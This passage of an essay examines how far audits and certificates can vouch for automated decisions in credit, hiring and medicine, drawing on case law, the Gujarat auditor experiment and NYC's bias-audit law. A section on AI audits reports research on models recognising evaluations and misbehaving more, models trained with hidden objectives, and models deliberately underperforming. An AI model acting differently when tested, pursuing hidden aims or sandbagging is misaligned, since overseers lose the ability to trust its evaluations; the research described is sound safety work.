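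SCHUFA therefore needed one of Article 22's exceptions. A section of German law allows businesses to use scores if, among other things, the data are demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. This condition resembles Regulation B's test, and the section might have supplied the legal authorisation that Article 22 requires. But the German court that referred the case doubted whether the section was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question to the German court. The GDPR's preamble also calls for appropriate statistical methods, but as a safeguard for people subject to automated decisions, so a European bureau needs both good statistics and a legal basis.

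The ruling doesn't give borrowers a right to have their loan applications decided without a score. A bank can still use a score if a loan officer really weighs it against other evidence, and borrowers can't easily tell whether the officer did.

A second case dealt with explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used the data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, for example that one fewer unpaid bill would have led to acceptance. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to show the information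 to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

American lenders have had to give reasons for their decisions since the 1970s, so Europe and the United States are closer on explanations than they might seem. They differ more in what else a person can demand. Under a new EU directive on consumer credit, which has applied since 20 November 2026, people whom lenders assess automatically can also ask for human intervention, give their side and have the decision reviewed. This is an appeal rather than an opt-out, but European borrowers can ask for it even when the data are correct.

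### American rules since 2025

Banks also test their models because their supervisors expect it. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on such testing. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends testing whether a model "performs as intended", normally validating it before first use, and monitoring it afterwards. It also recommends that the model be challenged by people with enough expertise and independence, and with enough standing in the bank to have it changed. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI.

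This guidance is far more detailed than anything in California's hiring rules, but it exists to protect banks. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A bank's accounts show the loans that went bad but not the good borrowers it turned away. A model can therefore satisfy the guidance while rejecting many people who would have repaid, as long as the bank is happy with the results.

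The new guidance is also explicitly optional. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of its models makes the bank unsafe or breaks the law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. In 2025 the OCC had already told small banks that they didn't have to validate their models every year.

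Five days after the new guidance came out, the CFPB published a more controversial change to Regulation B. Under the old commentary, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), people could challenge even neutral factors in a score using the "effects test", which covers a practice's results as well as the intention behind it. For example, a score might reward people for staying at one address and so disadvantage an ethnic group whose members move more often for work. The lender might then have had to justify using that factor. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has prohibited such a factor only if someone designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, to favour or disadvantage people intentionally.

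The consumer advocacy group NCLC criticizes the change in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The change may not survive, because it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Other laws, including some state laws, may still apply.

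The four requirements for a sound scoring system remain in place. But this change exposes a weakness in any rule like California's, which lets a business withhold an opt-out if its system doesn't "unlawfully" discriminate. If discrimination law becomes looser, a system that used to fail this condition can meet it without any improvement. The CFPB's change concerns lending, so it doesn't affect the warehouse, but a similar change to employment law could.

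### How far the precedent goes

Credit scoring shows that a society can run a very large system of automated decisions without letting people refuse them. Many borrowers have probably benefited from faster and more consistent decisions. Anyone who thinks every automated decision needs an opt-out has to explain why credit should have worked differently all this time, or accept that borrowers have been wronged on a huge scale.

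But the credit example gives little support to the idea that a quality test can replace refusal. Lenders had the right to score people whether or not they proved that their systems worked. In return for having no opt-out, borrowers received rights that apply however accurate the system is. If California had followed this model for hiring, the warehouse would have to consider, on request, any evidence a rejected applicant offered that her score was misleading. The state's general privacy law already lets her ask the employer to correct inaccurate data, but the evaluation exception doesn't require the employer to reconsider her afterwards.

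These rights also depend on enforcement. Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1 per cent in 2025, according to ProPublica's analysis of CFPB data. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Over the same period, the Trump administration halted most of the CFPB's work and tried to dismiss most of its staff. Both companies say that many complaints are illegitimate, and TransUnion says it changed how it handles those from third parties. But Equifax receives similar complaints, and its rate did not fall comparably. It had signed a legally binding agreement to improve its handling of disputes in January 2025, days before the administration changed.

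## How far audits and certificates can be relied on

Under Regulation B, lenders validate their own scoring systems. Even when a business uses an outside auditor, it usually chooses and pays that auditor. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its air and water, and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for false reports. But factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost up to 40,000 to do properly, so probably many auditors were skipping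 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for the reform, assigned each of these an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks earned more. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors, and near the end the engineers checked a sample of those auditors' readings too.

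The gap was largest for particles in chimney smoke. Auditors hired by the factories reported 7 per cent of readings over the legal limit, while the repeat checks found 59 per cent over it. The auditors reported 73 per cent of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell. Across all the air and water pollutants, the auditors reported about 16 per cent of readings over the limit, while the repeat checks found about 44 per cent.

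The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution when the factory wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Factories under the reform also polluted less, but most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, which gave factories slightly over the limit little reason to improve.

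The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. The results may also not carry over fully to software, because a pollution auditor measures a known quantity against a legal limit, and nobody has set a comparable standard for judging whether hiring software works.

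### What a pass is worth

Even so, the Gujarat figures help to show how much a weak audit can miss. Suppose that auditors examine 1,000 hiring systems, of which 300 are unsound, and pass 95 per cent of the sound ones, or 665 out of 700. Both assumptions are only for illustration, since nobody knows the real figures. The value of a pass then depends on how many of the unsound systems the auditors catch.

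| Unsound systems caught | Unsound systems that pass | All systems that pass | Share of passes that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (factory-paid auditors, smoke particles) | 264 | 929 | 28% |
| 35% (factory-paid auditors, all pollutants) | 195 | 860 | 23% |
| 60% (assumed) | 120 | 785 | 15% |
| 86% (reformed audits, all pollutants) | 42 | 707 | 6% |

The Gujarat catch rates are the share of readings that auditors reported as over the limit, divided by the share that really were over it. For smoke particles, that is 7 divided by 59. This assumes that every reading reported as over the limit really was, so the true catch rates may have been somewhat lower.

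Without an audit, 30 per cent of the systems would be unsound. An audit as weak as the one for smoke particles would still leave 28 per cent of the certified systems unsound, while one as good as the reformed audits would leave 6 per cent.

The result also depends heavily on how many systems were unsound to begin with. If only 100 of the 1,000 were unsound, and auditors caught just 35 per cent of them, 7 per cent of the systems that passed would be unsound. That is better than the 15 per cent in the table for much more careful auditors. So a regulator can't judge a certificate without some idea of what share of all systems on the market are unsound.

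### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. *Local Law 144 of 2021* says that an employer using such software must have an independent auditor examine it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The notice must tell applicants that they can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

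The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software advances 30 per cent of white applicants and 21 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software unless someone challenged it under discrimination law.

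These ratios also don't show whether the software picks good workers. If the warehouse chose applicants by lottery, it would probably get excellent ratios. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 of the city's audits that they could find, and some came close to testing a lottery. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too little real data, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores, so its results didn't show how the software treats people.

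Most audits did use data from real applicants, but often not the employer's own. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its applicants. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question, an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. If the unidentified applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

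For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same product and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its use. An employer with bad audit results also has a reason not to publish them, because rejected applicants could use them in a lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines.

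The city has done little to find out which employers are breaking the law. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

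The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly and examine audits more closely. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, although their firm sells these audits and would benefit from it.

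The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. The law tested a weak version of auditing, so its results don't show that audits of hiring software can't work. They do show that a legal duty to hire an auditor can lead to very few audits, and that applicants may not get an answer to their question from those audits.

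### A certificate for faulty breast implants

An auditor may also follow all the rules and still miss a serious fault. In 2010, French authorities discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The implants had a European safety certificate. PIP had appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, and TÜV had checked PIP's procedures and paperwork without testing the finished implants.

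Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much checking EU law had required. The Court ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that TÜV had no general duty to inspect the factory unannounced, examine the implants or read PIP's business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the rules. The Court added that certifiers are there to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim damages.

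National courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A French court held it liable in 2013, while German courts rejected such claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but held in another case in 2020 that a certifier could in principle owe patients damages. In February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that TÜV should have noticed that PIP's purchases of approved gel didn't match the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). A Paris court also found TÜV negligent in May 2021, according to AP's *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021).

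The Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). But three months later France's highest court quashed all or part of the 2021 appeal rulings and sent the dispute to a court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) also reports that the criminal courts treated the firm as a victim of PIP's fraud, because PIP had systematically given the firm's auditors false documents.

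TÜV's defence is reasonable regarding its own blame, but it doesn't help the patients, whose implants contained industrial silicone despite having a valid certificate. Thirteen years after the discovery, they still couldn't be sure who would pay. The EU now requires certifiers to inspect makers of medical devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

AI auditors who rely on a developer's documents are in much the same position as TÜV. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) prefer audits in which the company tests its own system and the auditor checks the evidence against public criteria. They argue that this is more efficient and that auditors who run the tests themselves may judge those tests less impartially. They accept that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.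 Most of them work for BABL AI, a firm that audits hiring software. After PIP, auditors would be sensible to repeat at least some of the company's tests on the system in use.

### The Epic sepsis model

A developer's figures can mislead without any fraud. One example is the sepsis model that Epic supplied to hospitals with its patient-record software. Epic used a common measure of accuracy, which is how often the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Epic reported a figure between 76 and 83 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

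In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Using about 38,500 hospital stays, they got a figure of 63 per cent. At the alert setting they tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

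Part of the difference probably came from how each side defined the illness. Epic's definition relied partly on billing records and the time treatment began, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't adjusted the model to their hospital, as it expected customers to do. Even if so, a hospital that saw only the published figures could easily have expected too much of the model.

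Epic released a new version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024, another Michigan team examined the older version. The model scored 87 per cent when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62 per cent when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It scored 53 per cent when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected sepsis. The model had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

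Since January 2025, US rules have required makers of certified health-record software to give hospitals information about how they tested AI tools. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping that requirement.

The warehouse could make the same mistake. Suppose its software predicts which applicants recruiters will like, and the seller counts each hire as a success. The software could score very well on that measure even if the applicants it favors pack boxes no faster than the others.

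### Faults that are hard to find in AI

A pollution reading goes out of date slowly unless the factory changes its equipment, but AI developers can change their systems overnight. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart under the same name. Accuracy on one set of questions about prime numbers fell from 84 per cent in the earlier version to 51 per cent in the later one. Mökander and Axente (2021) warn in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that test conditions may not match later use, and they recommend continuous monitoring. Recalls of AI medical devices, many within a year of authorisation, support their advice.

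Auditors may also see too little of the system. Most New York employers rent their hiring software, and *Null Compliance* notes that they and their auditors typically can't see the seller's training data or how the product works internally. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. Two auditors of the same product could therefore rely on very different evidence.

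Some products behave better during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. Advanced AI models may do this without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently because of it, but when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test that same year, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

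An ordinary scoring formula can't behave differently during an audit, because it applies the same calculation to every application. The risk is greater if an employer screens applicants with a general-purpose language model. An auditor could reduce that risk by mixing test applications in with real ones.

One way to test auditors is to plant a fault and see whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the aim. The three teams that discovered it could examine the model's training data and internal workings, while the team that failed could only use the model as a customer would.

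Automated auditors have done worse on the same problem. An AI agent that Anthropic tested in July 2025 found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when it could combine findings from many attempts. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a similar exercise in which one team made models deliberately underperform and a second team couldn't reliably tell those models from honest ones.

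Giving auditors more access to a model doesn't guarantee that they will find its faults, because they also need methods that can turn access into findings. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models with planted faults, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An automated auditor did best with tools that simply questioned the models in varied ways, and some tools that worked well on their own didn't help it. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault.

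These experiments make it hard to assume that a competent auditor will find a serious fault. They don't show how often auditors would find faults in hiring software, because the planted faults were unusual and some were deliberately hard to find. A regulator could test commercial auditors the same way, by giving them hiring software with known defects.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

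Two leading AI companies have recently given outside assessors much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. The company can't block their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

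OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works on topics agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These terms address the access problem better than New York's law does, and the right to publish means a company can't simply suppress a bad report. But each company still chose its assessors, a practice the Gujarat reform ended. An assessor who hopes to keep rare access may soften a criticism even if no money is involved. The redaction terms also matter, because readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

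The assessors mostly study the dangers of advanced models, so the warehouse couldn't use their work to judge whether a model chooses good packers. An employer that bought a hiring product built on one of these models would still need to test that product.

### Which systems the EU lets companies assess themselves

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Before selling such a system, the provider must show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets standards for data quality, accuracy and human oversight, among other things. For all of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside inspection. It prepares the technical documents, checks them against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its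 rules.

A stricter rule applies to some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers can assess their own systems only if official technical standards exist and they apply them in full. Otherwise, an outside certifier must be involved. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices or lifts goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve an outside certifier.

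If the warehouse were in the EU, the seller of its software would therefore vouch for its own product. The seller would have to repeat the assessment after a substantial change and monitor the system in use, and public authorities could demand its documents. This is more than California requires, because the seller has to produce evidence before anyone relies on the software. There is a case for starting with self-assessment, since few outside certifiers have experience with hiring systems and a rushed market might produce audits like New York's. But until an authority checks the documents, the assurance comes from the seller, which profits from the sale.

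These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards were late. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on a compromise text that delays the duties until 2 December 2027 for hiring software and other systems that are high-risk because of their use. For AI in regulated products, it delays them until 2 August 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

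A provider whose system passes the assessment can sell it, but a European employer couldn't use the CE mark to answer a request for human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU thus accepts a fairly weak form of assurance but relies on it for less than California does.

### What made audits more reliable

The strongest evidence is for changing who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment in Gujarat, together with repeat checks and rewards for accuracy. A similar scheme for hiring software could collect fees from employers, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat a fifth of their work. It would cost more, since the Gujarat scheme paid auditors nearly twice the usual price and paid for the repeat checks as well, though the usual price was low partly because auditors weren't doing the work.

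Professional qualifications alone seem to achieve much less. Gujarat's auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification, but they still produced false reports when the factories were paying them. Lam and colleagues reasonably want auditors to have standard training and accreditation, since an untrained auditor would probably miss a lot.

Auditors also need to examine the right thing. The PIP case is a strong argument for surprise visits and for testing the product itself. The sepsis model shows why a system should also be tested on the people who will be subject to it. The warehouse would therefore need to follow its own recruits to see who works well. It would also have to hire some applicants the software scored poorly, because otherwise nobody could find out how many good workers the software was turning away. Employers may dislike this, but they could limit the cost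 by hiring only a small random sample of these applicants.

Publishing audits makes it easier for others to catch an auditor's mistakes. Gerchick and colleagues found that some New York employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record. They recommend a public archive run by the enforcement agency, a standard format and a requirement to keep earlier versions. An archive would also help a regulator notice an auditor who never fails anyone.

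Finally, a bad audit result has to have consequences. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and the factories most at risk of this cleaned up the most. New York's law lets an employer keep using its software after a bad audit. In California, the natural consequence would be for applicants to regain their right to opt out as soon as the software failed an audit, without having to prove that it had misjudged them.

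## What a passed audit shows about one person

An employer can learn a good deal about its software from an honest and careful audit, even if a particular applicant learns very little. A hypothetical company with several warehouses receives 10,000 applications, 2,000 of them from people who would do the job well. Its software wrongly rejects 400 of those 2,000, and its recruiters would have rejected 700. An able applicant therefore has a 20 per cent risk of wrongful rejection by the software and a 35 per cent risk by a recruiter. If an auditor confirmed these figures, an able applicant who knew nothing else would be wise to choose the software.

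Forty of the able applicants have unusual work histories. One ran a family farm for ten years, and another took short contracts on ships. The software rejects 32 of the 40, while recruiters would have rejected 14. The software therefore more than doubles their risk of rejection, from 35 to 80 per cent. This is hard to see in the overall error rate because they make up only 2 per cent of the able applicants. If the software rejected only 14 of them, its overall error rate would fall from 20 to 19.1 per cent.

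The 40 needn't share a race, sex or age, so a test for discrimination could miss them too. An average can hide disparities even for protected groups. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's software recommended some of them. Overall, it recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But about 11 per cent of the positions the researchers could test individually failed the rule for Black applicants. A quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions.

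### Equally accurate models that reject different people

The company's software is also only one of many models that could have passed the same audit. A developer chooses which past records to train on, which facts about applicants to use and which random numbers to start with. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the seller could have supplied a rival model that also rejects 400 able applicants, but only 250 of the same people. Then 150 people are rejected because the seller picked this model, and the rival would have rejected 150 others instead.

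Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure this. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose results would change if the developer switched to a single competing model. They measured both on records of American defendants, using simple models that predicted who would reoffend. A model 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for more than 17 per cent of people, and 44 per cent got a different prediction from at least one such model. They think those people should have a say in which model an organisation uses.

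In principle, greater accuracy limits how often models can disagree. Two models that answer yes or no can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong about 10 per cent of people can disagree about at most 20 per cent. But Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, warn that developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to small choices made during development and so may disagree more. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a mathematical result that some multiplicity is unavoidable when data are finite.

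Two models can also make the same yes-or-no predictions but give the same case different scores. In an artificial example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models made identical yes-or-no predictions, but one put a case's risk at 9.3 per cent and the other at 40 per cent. That difference would matter if an employer interviewed people in order of score.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, looked for the people whose results depend most on chance. They trained 101 models on slightly different samples of the defendants' records and calculated how often any two models would agree about each person. For nearly a quarter of people, the models split almost evenly, so picking one model would have amounted to tossing a coin for them. Reoffending is hard to predict, and hiring models may not disagree as much, but an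 ordinary audit of a single model would not reveal whether they do.

Black and colleagues argue that accuracy can't justify one person's rejection, because an equally accurate model would have accepted her. The legal scholar Pauline Kim points out, however, that nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen. Kim is right that the 150 have no claim to the rival model, which would have treated 150 other people just as badly. But the employer can no longer tell the 150 that it had to reject them to choose accurately.

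Black and colleagues suggest that developers write down what they want from a model besides accuracy, such as similar error rates for different groups, and consider only models that meet those requirements. If several remain, the developer can combine them by majority vote or deliberately pick one at random. This would give rejected applicants an honest account of how the company chose, but it would not help the 250 whom both models reject.

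### When many employers use the same software

The 150 might do better at the next employer, unless it uses the same software. If five employers use that software with the same settings, all five reject the same 400 able applicants. If the five used separate systems that each independently rejected 20 per cent of able applicants, on average fewer than one of the 2,000 would be rejected by all five. Each employer's audit would show the same error rate in both cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that most improvements to individual models did little to reduce the number of people whom every system failed.

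According to Black and colleagues, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman hold that an arbitrary algorithm becomes a moral problem if its widespread use shuts the same person out of a broad range of opportunities. One employer's use of such an algorithm is not a problem in itself.

The pymetrics data contain some evidence of this. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended against 4 per cent every time, which is more than chance would predict. To test whether these people were unsuitable for any position, Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, and found that at least one model would have recommended each applicant. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had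 been independent.

Buying from different sellers may not solve the problem. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that models with shared training data produced more similar outcomes, and that this generally affected individuals more than groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models also tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models from different companies choose between pairs of invented job candidates. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model more useful. Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates by their qualifications. It also raised the share of candidates rejected by all ten models, from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, and made eight of the ten less favourable to older applicants. An auditor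 who tested any one of these models on how well it matched people to jobs would have seen an improvement.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think these worries are exaggerated. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A firm whose favourite has gone elsewhere will take the runner-up, so rejection by one firm needn't mean rejection by all. They also doubt that getting past a screening stage is worth much to someone who never gets the job. A shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one algorithm to check.

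This is a good answer to the claim that shared software leaves more people unemployed, but it is less help to the 32 people with unusual histories, who would keep losing jobs to others for the same mistaken reason. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would use recent job performance and new qualifications. But someone no employer will hire has no recent job performance to show. Hansson's test is whether a risky practice benefits each person exposed to it, and this would count against the software in that person's case.

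Employers may also lose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that even if a shared algorithm is more accurate for each firm, the firms may make worse decisions overall when they all adopt it. Separate judgements bring in more information, including about people whom one method undervalues. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this objection has some force but think a single system combining many different algorithms could meet it.

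### What the software is trained to find

In the warehouse example, the auditor knows who would work well. In practice, an audit usually compares the software's predictions with a target, which is the outcome its developer chose to predict. In 2022 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised the assumption in AI policy debates that AI products work. One reason for caution is that a product can accurately predict the wrong target.

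For each position, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job and trained a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. Such a model measures how closely an applicant resembles the current staff. Those staff may be excellent workers, but they may also be alike because the employer has always recruited from the same places. Someone who spent ten years on a farm could fail for being different, even if she would have packed boxes well.

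If the warehouse's software had this target, an audit might count its rejection of the 32 as correct, because they don't resemble the staff. The auditor would then report 368 mistakes, and the error rate would exclude the people with the strongest complaint.

Other fields have the same problem. Black and colleagues mention a healthcare system that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. A patient who can't get to a doctor may be very ill even though their care costs very little.

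Angelina Wang and colleagues extend the criticism to predictive optimisation, which means making decisions about people based on machine learning predictions of their futures. According to a summary by Digital Government Hub, the practice can raise concerns that make its use illegitimate, and their paper challenges claims about its accuracy, efficiency and fairness. The most useful lesson for the warehouse is to examine the choice of target before measuring accuracy.

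### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), Cen and Raghavan argue that even high accuracy can't show that a rule suits a particular person, because accuracy is an average. They say an organisation shouldn't presume that the rule suits her, and should take reasonable care to rule out that she is an exception before harming her. They would require more care when the possible harm is greater.

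They ask how much harm the decision could do, how far the rule considers the person's own circumstances, and how uncertain its prediction remains. More information about the person often helps. If the software's only information is that the farmer has no previous employer, it can't distinguish her from someone who hasn't worked for ten years. But more detail can also make its prediction less reliable, because fewer past cases match a more detailed description. Some uncertainty will always remain. For example, a student's results may depend on friends she hasn't met yet.

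Cen and Raghavan find a precedent in criminal law. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences in North Carolina, because a court must consider each offender's character and circumstances before imposing a death sentence. They contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after consulting a risk score whose method was a trade secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because using gender made the score more accurate. Cen and Raghavan object that overall accuracy couldn't show whether the score was suitable for Loomis.

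An applicant could claim this right without proving that the software was wrong about her, which is often impossible. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would wrong even those who got the right sentence. Software can also make a mistake without violating the right, if the organisation took enough care. The right therefore mainly changes who has to prove what, rather than letting people opt out whenever they dislike a result. Someone challenging a decision would have to show a lack of care. The organisation could answer that doing better would cost too much or harm others, and the challenger could then propose a workable alternative.

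The idea fits bail better than hiring. A judge who is unsure about a defendant can choose the less harmful option and release him. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies can't do this, because accepting one doubtful applicant means turning away another. In hiring, the right makes more sense as an employer's duty to look again before rejecting someone. A brief look might be enough for one ordinary vacancy, but rejection does more harm if the same software screens applicants for every warehouse in the area.

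### Recruiters generalise too

A recruiter who distrusts people with gaps in their careers is also applying a rule, probably one that nobody has tested. Another recruiter, or the same one on a different day, might choose differently. In the example, the software rejects 300 fewer able people than recruiters would. It would therefore be odd to have recruiters judge all 2,000 people in order to protect 32 from the software's crude generalisation, since the recruiters' generalisations are even cruder.

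Cen and Raghavan accept that people rely on averages, but they think human mistakes are more varied. If five recruiters independently rejected 35 per cent of able applicants, only about ten of the 2,000 would be rejected by all five. The shared software makes fewer mistakes at each employer but rejects the same 400 people at all five.

Real recruiters don't decide fully independently, because they may share prejudices. Still, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the number of applicants rejected by every firm was very close to what independent decisions would produce. But prejudice against unusual careers might be more uniform than those applications could reveal.

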